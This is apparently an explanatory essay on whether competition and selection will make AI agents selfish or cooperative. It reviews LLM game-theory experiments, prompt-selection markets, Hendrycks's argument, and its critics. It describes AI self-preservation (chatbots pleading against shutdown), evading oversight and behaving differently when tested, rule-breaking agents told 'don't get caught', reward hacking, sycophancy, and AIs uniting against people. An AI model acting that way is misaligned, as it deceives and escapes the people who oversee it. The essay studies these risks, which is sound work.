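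In an experiment reported in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016), university students took a test of abstract reasoning and, two days later, played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with others who had similar scores. The students did not know how the researchers had grouped them. In each round, two cooperators earned 48 points each and two defectors earned 25 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator earned 12. After every round there was a 75 percent chance of another with the same partner.

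The high and low scorers began at about the same level of cooperation. By the end, the high scorers cooperated in 80 to 90 percent of rounds and the low scorers in about 40 percent. The low scorers more often defected just after both players had cooperated, gaining 2 points immediately at the risk of losing 23 in every later round. Proto and colleagues compare this to a known lapse in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. In two other games, where nobody could gain even briefly by breaking a cooperative arrangement, the two groups maintained cooperation equally well.

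The high-scoring students seem to have been better at acting on their long-term interests, which favoured cooperation in the first version of the game. Intelligence was not making them kinder. When the chance of another round was only 50 percent, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one unusual session. The two groups also gave similar answers when asked afterwards whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice.

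The advantage may also depend on capable players meeting each other. When students of all abilities played together without knowing one another's scores, cooperation rose over time among high and low scorers alike. But in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players trusted lower-scoring partners less. Artificial agents of very different abilities will often meet, and they may well know which model they are dealing with.

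### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long working before it answers. This makes it better at mathematics and planning, so comparing reasoning models with models that answer directly is a rough way to see how added capability affects cooperation.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) used a one-round public goods game with four players. Each player keeps its money or puts it in a pool, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Every dollar contributed costs the contributor a net 50 cents and gives the other three players $1.50 in total, so the ratio of benefit to cost is 3, as in the donation game above. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model contributed.

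| Developer and models | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o; o1) | 96 | 20 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash; Flash Thinking) | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek (V3; R1) | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off; on) | 99 | 93 |

Most of these pairs are different models, which may differ in more than reasoning. But Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o work through the decision in steps. Its contribution rate fell from 96 percent to 33 percent with fifteen steps, and most of the fall came within the first five or six. In one trial, GPT-4o wrote the list of steps itself, and the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", though nobody had asked it to be selfish. It seems to have treated the game as something to win.

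The high rates in the first column are also weak evidence of concern for others. In the experiments of Huynh and colleagues, several newer models kept contributing to a pool even when it helped nobody, and reasoning may simply interrupt such a habit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most important exception, because it kept contributing after it had worked through the problem. Reasoning therefore doesn't always lead to free-riding, and whether it does may depend on how the developer trained the model.

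When GPT-4o and o1 played together for ten rounds, o1 earned more than its partners by free-riding on their contributions. But all-o1 groups earned only 740 points on average, compared with 3,932 for all-GPT-4o groups. An operator would therefore copy o1 when comparing members of a mixed group, but GPT-4o when comparing whole groups.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models in a game where they chose each round whether to join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other. Each game had seven copies of one model and lasted fifteen rounds. Every copy received 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute, and contributing 5 or fewer counted as free-riding. The four models without special training in reasoning never free-rode, while o1-mini did so 69 percent of the time and o1-preview 51 percent.

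As the researchers raised the reasoning effort of a third reasoning model, o3-mini, from low to medium to high, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, but it also rode free more often and wasted more tokens. At high effort, it made large contributions two thirds of the time and rode free 30 percent of the time. Copies of the model at this setting also punished one another so much that they averaged 37 tokens a round, fewer than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

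All these models are now several generations old. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compares five newer small models with downloadable weights, three of them reasoning models and two ordinary instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests. Each played 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against a programmed partner that was either generous or extortionate, meaning built to profit from the other player's cooperation. On average, the reasoning models cooperated 29 percentage points more with the generous partner than with the extortionate one. The instruction-tuned models made almost no distinction (−3 points), and one of them, Llama, cooperated more after a partner had just exploited it.

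Jung and colleagues conclude that reasoning models pursue short-term gains and destabilise cooperation, but some of their results suggest otherwise. In single rounds with strangers they had no information about, the reasoning models cooperated 60 percent of the time and the instruction-tuned models 20 percent. The reasoning models also responded more to a stranger's good reputation and to being told that others would see their choice. When nobody would see it, however, they sometimes cooperated less with a partner who had a perfect reputation than with one whose reputation was slightly worse, perhaps because the perfect partner seemed safest to exploit.

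When the reasoning model Qwen3-8B received a one-sentence reminder that the best move in one round may not give the highest total score, the gap between its cooperation with generous and with extortionate partners grew from 53 to 80 percentage points. Qwen evidently had not been fully using its ability to cooperate for long-term gain. The same reminder did not help Llama.

This comparison is weak evidence on its own, because it covers only five models and one of the three reasoners (Olmo) barely distinguished between partners. But it fits the results from the evolved networks and the students. In each case, greater capability made cooperation depend more on whether it benefited the cooperator. That raises cooperation when partners respond to good treatment and lowers it when they can't.

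### When judging others is hard

Cooperating only with the right partners takes mental work, which can go wrong. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when it does, using a simulated band of hunter-gatherers who were all instances of the language model GPT-5-mini. Each run began with eight agents, two of each of four types. Selfish agents cared only for themselves, kin-focused agents also cared for relatives, reciprocal agents for those who reciprocated, and universal agents for everyone. They gathered plants, hunted, shared food, robbed, fought and had children, who inherited their parents' type exactly.

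In the baseline, the agents could see one another's types and had two rounds of talk before acting. The researchers then made food scarce, allowed only one round of talk, or hid the types. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members after 80 steps. More than one type could survive in the same run.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
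|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| One round of talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Once the types were hidden, the reciprocal agents had to judge from behaviour who deserved their help. They sometimes mistook a cooperative agent for a selfish one and lost a useful partner. Universal agents could not make that mistake because they helped everyone, and others soon learned their reputation. The universal agents survived in all four runs.

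Zhou and colleagues call this "the cost of moral judgment" and argue that universal agents do best whenever judging others takes a lot of effort. They count the setting with one round of talk as a second example, but the reciprocal agents survived more often there, by three runs to two. The remaining evidence is four runs with hidden types, which makes the idea plausible but does not establish it. Since every agent ran on the same model, the differences between types did not come from differences in general ability. If the result holds up, a disposition that requires little judgment can beat a more discriminating one wherever judgment is unreliable. Greater capability might then favour the discriminating type by improving its judgments.

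The selfish agents survived in only 4 of the 20 runs, but this is limited evidence about software agents. Newborns in this world start with very little health and usually need a parent to feed them, and the researchers defined selfish agents as ones that do not feed their young. Hunting also went better in groups. Software agents have no infants to feed, so the penalty for not feeding them would not carry over.

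### Selection on correlated traits

The evolutionary biologist Russell Lande worked out in 1979 what happens when selection acts on several traits at once, in a paper on the evolution of brain and body size. His equation is

Δz̄ = Gβ.

Here Δz̄ is the list of changes in the average of each trait over one generation. The list β contains the selection gradients. A trait's gradient is the amount by which an individual's relative fitness rises when that trait increases by one unit and the other traits stay the same. G is a table of inherited variation. Its diagonal holds the inherited variance of each trait, and its other entries hold the covariances, which measure how far two traits are inherited together. For capability and prosociality, the equation becomes

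- change in capability = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂
- change in prosociality = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

The term G₁₂β₁ in the second line is the part of the change in prosociality that comes from selection for capability. It can be large even if nobody rewards or penalises prosocial behaviour.

Suppose both traits have an inherited variance of 1, so G₁₂ equals their correlation r. Suppose also that selection favours capability with a gradient of 0.5 and acts against prosociality with a gradient of −0.1, because helping lowers the helper's own fitness, as it does for donors in a well-mixed population. Then capability changes by 0.5 − 0.1r per generation and prosociality by 0.5r − 0.1.

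| Correlation r | Change in capability | Change in prosociality |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.55 | −0.35 |
| 0 | +0.50 | −0.10 |
| 0.2 | +0.48 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.45 | +0.15 |

Prosociality rises if r, its correlation with capability, is above 0.2, even though it lowers the fitness of every agent that has it. This threshold is the strength of selection against prosociality divided by the strength of selection for capability. If helping reduced fitness four times as much, with a gradient of −0.4, r would have to exceed 0.8. A weak correlation is therefore enough when customers care a lot about capability and helping reduces fitness only slightly.

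The equation is reliable for only one or a few generations, because G changes. In the donation game, efficient cooperators spread only until an efficient defector appeared, and such defectors weaken the correlation between efficiency and cooperation. In animals, the right mutation may take a long time to arise, but a developer who notices that customers would pay for a capable agent without the generosity can try to build one deliberately. A correlation offers lasting protection only if both traits depend on the same mechanism, so that removing prosociality also damages capability.

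### A market that selected for short answers

In the simulated markets of Pilgrim and colleagues, selection on one trait also changed another. Each market contained 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The agents had no calculator, only a tool for submitting answers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

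Agents in one market lost 500 units for each wrong answer, however long their working. Agents in the other lost 1 unit for every token of output (a word or part of a word), whether or not their answers were right. Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent by picking one of the five most profitable survivors at random and having the model rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation". The agents never learned the payment rule, had no memory of earlier rounds and received no feedback, so none of them could adapt its own behaviour to the market.

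A third condition had no payments. In every round, two randomly chosen agents left, and rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts took their places. This control was necessary because a model that rewrites prompts may tend to change them in a particular direction, for instance by making them more thorough, even without selection. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
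|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The payment rules explain the selection pressure. In the first market, an agent has to be right 80 percent of the time to break even, and at 37 percent accuracy it loses an average of 215 units a round. In the second market, an agent that uses 309 tokens loses 209 units a round and goes bankrupt in the fifth round. One that uses 160 tokens still loses money but lasts about three times as long.

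Accuracy collapsed in the second market although it had no price there. The surviving prompts included lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Without a calculator, the model needs to write out its working to multiply five-digit numbers, so prompts that suppressed the working also reduced accuracy. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82, which was about as strong in the control as in the two markets. Selection therefore acted on a link that already existed in the model.

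The control's answers also drifted somewhat towards being longer and more accurate. With ten runs the drift was not statistically significant, but it is large enough that some of the rise to 94 percent may have come from the rewriting. In the final round, the first market was significantly more accurate than the control but did not use significantly more tokens. The second market was significantly less accurate than the control and used significantly fewer tokens. It is the clearer case of selection because it moved against the drift. In eight of its ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which happened in none of the control runs.

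This experiment measured accuracy, not prosociality, because the agents never met and so could not help or harm one another. It showed that the mechanism in Lande's equation operates on prompts and can work within 25 rounds, but it did not estimate r for capability and prosociality, which is unknown in artificial agents.

Some evidence suggests that r need not be zero. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a study in which training models to write insecure code also made them misbehave in unrelated ways, so a narrow change in skill can shift a general disposition. To estimate r, researchers would have to produce many variants of an agent, score each one on a range of tasks and on giving help that leaves it worse off, and check that copies inherit both traits. The estimate might hold only for the technology available at the time. If the arithmetic agents had been allowed a calculator, short answers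 could have been correct, and most of the correlation of 0.82 would probably have disappeared. Comparisons of reasoning models differ even in the sign of the effect. In single games with strangers, the reasoning models tested by Li and Shirado cooperated less than their direct-answering counterparts, while those tested by Jung and colleagues cooperated more.

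## The argument that selection favours selfish AI

If selection for capability could carry prosociality up or down with it, the outcome might seem impossible to predict. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, disagrees. Hendrycks, who directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, argues that competition will tend to put selfish AIs in the most powerful positions, even if many developers try to build kind ones. His argument has four steps:

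1. Competition between companies and between countries makes natural selection a dominant force in AI development.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
3. The mechanisms that sustain altruism among humans fail between AIs and humans.
4. So the most influential AIs will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" as biologists do, to describe behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, such as its genes or code, often at the expense of others. The behaviour counts as selfish whatever its motive. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both. Male lions often kill cubs that other males fathered, because the mothers then mate again sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear among lions.

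On this definition, an AI that takes over a job and leaves someone unemployed is often behaving selfishly, even if it has no concept of a person. So is a chatbot whose pleas make people reluctant to switch it off, or an AI that helps engineers build better systems that happen to be harder to inspect. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, calls traits selfish if they expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. Hendrycks also counts an AI as selfish if it is generous to other AIs but not to people, because similar AIs carry much of the same information.

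He illustrates the argument with a story he calls speculative. Companies give their agents goals along with constraints, such as "don't break the law". Some less responsible companies say "don't get caught breaking the law" instead. Their agents have every option the law-abiding agents have and a few more, so they do slightly better, and competitors copy them. Companies also stop checking agents that have gone months without a mistake, and let them control bank accounts, staff and other AIs. Eventually AIs design their own successors, and people no longer have much influence over what those successors are like.

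### Whether competition decides

Hendrycks considers it certain that natural selection will act on AIs, because they meet Lewontin's three conditions. He writes that the intensity of the selection remains an open question. It depends on how fast AIs adapt, how many different kinds there are and how fiercely their makers compete.

He argues from history that competition has already made AI harder to understand and control. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned chess two decades later by playing against itself, was much stronger, but nobody could inspect how it chose its moves in the same way. Language models then acquired abilities that their developers had neither planned nor predicted. At each stage, developers accepted less transparency in return for better performance.

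This shows that competition can erode a safety property, but not that it favours selfishness. The history is also one-sided, because although a language model is harder to inspect than Deep Blue, its user can tell it in ordinary words what not to do. Another of Hendrycks's examples, aviation, points the other way. Airlines compete hard, but only within the rules of a regulator that must approve every new aircraft design, and deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95 percent over twenty years.

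One objection is that people, unlike nature, choose what to breed, and could breed AIs for gentleness as they did with dogs. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) notes that people will, at least at first, decide which AI systems receive computing resources, and so which lineages grow. Hendrycks replies that competition often forces these choices, as when a manager must install the most profitable agent or go out of business. He therefore sees little point in separating artificial from natural selection, and suggests that nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection.

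Hendrycks is right that a buyer under pressure has little freedom. But if every purchase under competition counts as natural selection, we can predict little about which traits will spread just from the fact that selection is happening. That depends on what customers, employers and regulators reward, and they may reward honesty. Hendrycks's argument is stronger once AIs design AIs, because a system's traits then depend partly on how successfully earlier systems designed and propagated their descendants, as *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* puts it.

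Hendrycks also expects AI evolution to be extremely fast, with millions or billions of generations in a human lifetime. But the number of generations matters only if new variants keep appearing. Computers can compare redundant copies of a file and correct the errors, so a billion rounds of copying could leave a program unchanged. Rapid evolution would require people or AIs to keep changing the programs, and whoever makes the changes has some influence over their direction.

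### Selfish behaviour without selfish motives

Hendrycks argues from animal examples and the instability of altruism that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. The donation game supports this argument, at least when agents meet at random. But he also concludes that the most influential AIs "will have no motivation to cooperate with humans". This does not follow, because his definition of selfishness leaves out motives.

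Suppose people keep the assistants that seem to care about them and delete the rest. Caring then helps an assistant to spread, so an assistant that sincerely cares about its user is selfish in Hendrycks's sense, even though it is kind. An uncaring assistant might spread just as well by pretending to care, but to pretend successfully it has to understand its situation, hide its aims and wait for the right moment. Critics of the argument have suggested that people could remove uncaring AIs before they learn to do this.

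Hendrycks doubts that weeding out selfish agents would work if the agents were intelligent. Societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because many aggressive people behave well whenever they might be caught. Similarly, Volkswagen fitted cars with software that reduced their emissions during official tests but not in normal driving.

How much an agent gains from weaker constraints depends on how often people catch cheating. Suppose breaking a rule earns an agent's owner 3 and the fine is 30. Cheating pays on average only if the chance of being caught is below one in ten. At one in five, an agent that cheats loses an average of 3 each time, so an agent that never considers cheating does better. An agent that could estimate the risk correctly would do better than both, because it would cheat only when the chance was below one in ten. Hendrycks's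 claim that agents with weaker constraints win is therefore most convincing for very capable agents under poor supervision.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a more direct objection. Animals evolved to compete for resources, which explains their drive to dominate, whereas people select AI for being useful. Selection for usefulness should make AI submissive, or even sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear), which is the opposite of selfish.

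But sycophancy can be selfish in Hendrycks's sense, and he expects it too. He lists both being useful and merely appearing useful among the traits that help an AI spread. If a chatbot praises a customer's foolish investment and the customer renews the subscription, the chatbot has spread at the customer's expense, even if it was submissive. The two works agree that selection could produce AIs that please people too much, but disagree about whether it would also produce AIs that seek power. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* identifies a weakness in the analogy with lions. Customers choosing between chatbots reward power-seeking only if it makes a chatbot more useful to them or harder to replace.

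Other critics reply that groups of altruists can outcompete groups of egoists. A group of cooperators in the donation game earns more than a group of defectors, so it will grow faster if it can keep defectors out. AIs might do this better than animals because they could inspect one another's code before cooperating. An altruistic AI would also have good reason to give its copies the same goals, so few defectors would arise inside the group.

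Inspecting code is harder than this suggests, because a neural network's goals are not written down anywhere in its weights. Even if AIs solved that problem, the altruism would be among AIs. Hendrycks accepts that AIs may well cooperate with one another. But chimpanzees are often generous within their own troop and vicious towards others, and he fears that AIs would treat people the way chimpanzees treat other troops. A group of AIs alone would outcompete a group that included people, unless the people contributed something.

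### Whether human altruism would carry over

Hendrycks therefore considers whether each mechanism that sustains altruism among people would protect people from AIs. Reciprocity, the exchange of favours, lasts as long as both sides have something to offer. People seldom cooperate with ravens, because ravens can do little for them, and people may eventually be able to do little for AIs. An AI's good reputation among humans would lose its value for the same reason.

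Hendrycks argues that kinship would make AIs favour other AIs. Selection favours altruism towards relatives when the ratio of cost to benefit is smaller than relatedness, but he writes that it must be greater. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, for example, relatedness has to exceed one third. His conclusion still holds, because people and AIs are not related at all in the required sense.

Hendrycks also considers the hope that intelligent AIs would discover morality by reasoning. For this to protect people, moral claims would have to be true or false and open to discovery, the true ones would have to be good for humans, and AIs would have to act on them. If each condition had an independent 80 percent chance of holding, there would be only about a 50 percent chance that all three hold. He adds that some respectable moral theories might not favour people. An AI that wanted to maximise total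 pleasure might decide that digital minds produce it more efficiently than humans do.

The discussion of reciprocity is the most open to dispute, because AIs still need people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models this dependence formally. People can restore AI systems after failures and give extra resources to the ones whose behaviour they like, so an AI can benefit from helping people. Selection may then favour a mixture of helpful and self-directed behaviour, because the mixture produces more long-run growth than either alone. But people must direct their support accurately to the AIs that deserve it. Below a minimum accuracy, selection favours no helpful behaviour, even when the AIs cannot restore themselves.

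A simpler calculation than the one in that model shows roughly why. One AI gives up 1 unit to help a person and another does nothing. The person has a reward worth 2 units and gives it to whichever AI seems to have helped, identifying the right one with probability a. The helper's expected gain is 2a − 1 and the idler's is 2(1 − a), so the helper does better only if a is above 0.75. An idler that is good at appearing useful may push a below that level. Hendrycks's warnings about deception therefore matter for reciprocity, because AIs that depend completely on people may still gain nothing by helping them.

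Altruism may also outlast the conditions that produced it. In *The Evolution of Morality*, the philosopher Richard Joyce observed that a psychological mechanism can be an adaptation even if some of the behaviour it causes is not adaptive. People rescue stranded whales, which will never repay them. An AI that acquired a broad concern for others while people were still useful might keep it afterwards. Hendrycks would point to how people treat cows, and both examples accurately describe human behaviour.

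### Altruists who wait

Hendrycks calls his most extreme prediction "fitness convergence". He argues that if AIs can edit their own values, those that value anything other than their own fitness will lose to those that value only their fitness, until only fitness maximisers have any influence.

Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes where such a process might lead. In one scenario, minds running on computers hand over more and more of their thinking to efficient specialised modules, until the economy is flourishing but nobody conscious is left to enjoy it. In another, people are still conscious, but unrewarding work has replaced everything they enjoyed. Bostrom notes that humour, art and play may have spread because they helped our ancestors reproduce, and could disappear once they no longer help. Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI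 Workshop* (2025), traces human values to Malthusian competition, in which populations grow until resources run short, so competition cannot always be hostile to those values. Bostrom, however, is worried about what happens when the conditions of competition change.

According to the patient-altruist reply, competition may be ruthless but need not eliminate altruists, because an agent's behaviour in the meantime can differ from what it ultimately wants.

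Suppose two lineages of AIs start with 1 unit of resources each, and each could grow by 10 percent per period. The first puts everything into growth. The second gives away a little in every period and so grows by 9 percent. After 100 periods, the first has about 13,800 units and the second about 5,500. The second lineage's size relative to the first is

(1.09 / 1.10)^100 ≈ 0.40.

After 500 periods it would be about 0.01, so giving up one percentage point of growth for long enough is almost as bad as giving up everything.

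Altruism reduces an agent's fitness only when the agent diverts resources before competition ends. A third lineage is as altruistic as the one that gives throughout, but it postpones its giving. It grows by 10 percent per period and reaches 13,800 units, the same as the rival that gives nothing. If the competition then ends, it can give away about 8,250 units and still be as large as the lineage that gave throughout. That lineage gave about 610 units over the 100 periods, if each gift was 1 percent of its resources.

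The researcher Carl Shulman made this argument about the colonisation of space. He imagined one civilisation that wants to create happy lives across the universe and another that only wants to expand. The first can send out self-copying probes almost as fast as the second, and start creating happy lives once there are no more galaxies to claim. Each probe would have to carry the instruction to do this later, and Shulman guessed that the extra weight might slow the probes by one part in a trillion, which over 10 billion light years leaves them a hundredth of a light year behind. The race ends eventually because the expansion of the universe puts all but a limited number of galaxies permanently out of reach.

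Christiano (2013) generalised the point in *Why might the future be good?*. Natural selection has mostly produced animals that pursue food, safety and mates directly. He argues that this is because animals do not plan backwards from distant goals and their offspring inherit their values very imperfectly. Agents without these limits would all see the same reasons to survive and gather resources, whatever their final goals, so selection would not favour one final goal over another. It would favour patience, because agents that care about the distant future save and invest more, and eventually own more.

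Patient agents are not necessarily altruistic, since an agent that wants to fill the universe with copies of itself can wait as long as an altruist can. If 1 percent of patient agents are altruists at the start, selection between equally patient agents leaves that share at about 1 percent. Christiano is optimistic because he thinks people's preferences about the distant future mostly resemble their moral views, but he calls this an empirical question he is not well equipped to answer.

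The altruistic goal must also last for 100 periods. It has no effect on behaviour during that time, so selection does nothing to preserve it. If careless retraining or rewriting removes it from 1 percent of the lineage's members in each period, only 37 percent will still have it at the end. Exact copying would prevent this, but operators today change their agents all the time, and an instruction about generosity in the distant future is easy to delete.

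The competition also has to end, or at least slow down, because an altruist that waits for the end of a market with no foreseeable end never gives anything. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has asked whether good values might be at an inherent disadvantage against "locust-like" values aimed only at growth and power, even if people had solved the technical problem of giving AIs the values they intend. One reader of his talk guessed that doing nothing about such locusts would reduce the future's value by about 20 percent, but thought serious precautions would be necessary if attacking in space turns out to be easier than defending. In that case, anyone who stopped growing to do good could lose everything to a neighbour who kept growing.

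Waiting also has a drawback for people living alongside these agents. In the donation game, a patient altruist defects until the competition is over, so selection does not remove it, but the average payoff still falls towards zero because nobody is donating. The patient-altruist reply therefore refutes the claim that competition must strip agents of every value except fitness, but not the claim that competition makes them behave selfishly while it lasts.

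### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks does establish that harmful behaviour can become common without anyone wanting it, if competition pushes people to copy whichever agents spread best. Whether it will is an empirical question. The answer depends on how much the market rewards harmful behaviour compared with real usefulness, how reliably people can tell a helpful AI from one that only looks helpful, and how long AIs go on needing people. His remedies are meant to change these conditions.

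Some of the remedies Hendrycks proposes concern the individual AI. Developers could train it to consult a simulated "moral parliament", in which each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability of being right, and the delegates bargain and vote. However, training objectives are easy to game. One AI learned to score points in a boat-racing game by circling the same three targets and never finished the course. Hendrycks therefore also recommends adding an artificial conscience, which is a separate module that blocks immoral actions, and developing tools for inspecting what goes on inside the AI.

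Like cooperation in the donation game, installing a conscience may put a company at a disadvantage, because it rules out some profitable actions that competitors can still take. Rules that apply to everyone would remove that disadvantage, which is why Hendrycks's institutional proposals matter more to his argument than the conscience does. He wants international cooperation and aviation-style AI regulation to "extinguish" the competitive pressures. Bostrom had gone further, arguing that controlling evolution would require a "singleton", a single decision-making authority at the top of the world order.

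Hendrycks also proposes an AI "Leviathan", a coalition of cooperating AIs that would restrain any AI trying to seize power, much as bands of human foragers have joined forces against bullies. He admits that the coalition would fail against an AI stronger than all the others combined, and that AIs able to unite against a bully could also unite against people.

His most contentious proposal is to give AIs no rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to decide which AIs survive. This policy might do great harm to AIs that could suffer, so he also advises against building them.

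## Selection by developers and markets

Most of Hendrycks's remedies depend on people still deciding which AIs get copied. While they do, they can reward generosity. Suppose a developer watches agents play the donation game and gives a bonus of 2 to each one that donates. If a share x of the population cooperates, cooperators earn 3x − 1 + 2 and defectors earn 3x, so cooperators are ahead by 1 at every value of x. This works even when agents meet at random and don't recognise one another. But the developer has to want generous agents and be able to identify them.

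### Breeders and ecosystems

The bonus is an example of breeder selection, in which humans decide which systems to copy and by what criteria. Developers do this routinely when they generate many versions of a prompt or a model, score them on a test and keep the best for another round. In ecosystem selection, systems spread or vanish through open competition that nobody directs. Nobody awards a bonus there, so an agent that gives up 1 unit to help a stranger has 1 unit less to use for copying itself.

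Around 1990, the biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a well-known artificial ecosystem. Small programs copied themselves inside a sealed-off part of a computer's memory and competed for space and processing time. Ray had not written any cheats, but programs soon evolved without their own copying instructions, using their neighbours' instead. Other programs then evolved to exploit these parasites. Müller and colleagues argue that selfish replication in open environments reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

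Some systems are harder to classify. Müller and colleagues think the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code, comes closer to an ecosystem. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, objects that programming tests chosen by humans still determine which of its agents have offspring. He seems right about that system. Models that anyone can download and alter are a harder case, because thousands of users, hobbyists and competitors each choose what to copy. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry compares it to the Middle Ages, when countless farmers bred crops without a central plan and often without thinking about it. He adds that such varied tastes should make one selfish type less likely to win everywhere.

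In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators will find the distinction hard to use until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They want risk assessments to cover how far a whole system of agents can evolve, as well as what the underlying model can do.

### The domestication argument

Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks's argument switches between two meanings of natural selection. To show that selection acts on AIs, he needs only Lewontin's three conditions, which dog breeding meets as well as evolution in the wild does. But his evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from wild animals such as lions. His conclusion therefore applies to blind selection, and Boudry and Friederich doubt that market selection is blind.

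They grade evolutionary processes with a scheme from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argued in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) that a population can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions:

- Copying should be accurate but not perfect.
- The fitness landscape should be smooth, which means that small changes usually make small differences to success. Software often fails this test, because one wrong character can stop a program from running.
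- Success should depend on an individual's own features. An assistant that spreads only because it comes installed on a popular phone does not meet this condition.
- Some parts should specialise in reproduction, as egg and sperm cells do in animals.

Boudry and Friederich add a further dimension, the degree to which intelligent agents direct the process, and consider it the most important one for AI. People can direct both which changes occur and which are kept, but deciding which to keep matters more. A breeder who starts with random mutations can still get the animal she wants by choosing which ones to breed.

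Many breeds of dog are meek and obedient because people killed the aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. But breeders have also produced vicious fighting dogs. Boudry and Friederich write that in domesticated evolution, "everything depends on the desires of the breeders". By "domesticated" they mean only that humans control reproduction. House cats barely qualify, because most of them choose their own mates. Current AI models are domesticated in this sense, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. Domesticated AIs are not necessarily safe, since an army could breed them to kill.

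One objection is that an AI that understood which traits its breeders wanted could pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would do this only if it were already selfish, so the objection assumes what it is supposed to prove. For selection to produce selfishness gradually, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the designers noticing and responding, and Boudry and Friederich see no compelling reason to expect that.

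This reply is effective against the idea that natural selection would create a scheming AI from nothing, but less effective against a simpler process. If breeders reward agents that look helpful, agents that merely look helpful will spread, whether or not any of them is selfish or understands the criteria.

### Belyaev's foxes

Nobody recorded the early breeding of dogs, but an experiment on foxes shows what direct selection for temperament can do. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from fur farms for tameness alone. Lyudmila Trut, who took over the experiment after his death, described it in her 1999 article *Early Canid Domestication*. Every month an experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it, and scored its reaction. The researchers usually let no more than 5 percent of the males and about 20 percent of the females breed.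 They didn't train the foxes and kept contact with people brief, so that differences in tameness would be largely inherited.

Pups that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters, as dogs do, first appeared in the sixth generation. They made up 18 percent of the tenth generation, 35 percent of the twentieth, and 70 to 80 percent by the time Trut wrote.

The tame foxes also had lower levels of stress hormones and became fertile earlier. About 12 percent had a white star on the head, compared with under 1 percent of ordinary farm foxes. In 2005, Brian Hare and colleagues reported that tame fox pups could follow a person's pointing finger to hidden food as well as dog puppies, and better than foxes from an unselected line. Nobody had bred them for this skill. It seems to have come with the tameness, as Lande's equation allows when two traits are inherited together.

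Some of these accompanying traits may be older than the experiment. Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the foxes descended from Canadian farm animals, and that photographs from the 1920s show friendly foxes with white patches. The change in temperament is much better established than the changes in the other traits.

Breeders can therefore shift a disposition within a few generations if they select for it directly and strictly. Tameness differs from prosociality, however, because a tame fox likes people and does not fear them but gives up nothing for their benefit. The pups also did not know that the stroking was a test, so their reactions were good evidence of their temperament. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people test language models, so they may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

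### The exchange over evolvable AI

In a warning published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. They suggest that its arrival could be a new "major transition", biologists' term for changes as large as the origin of multicellular life.

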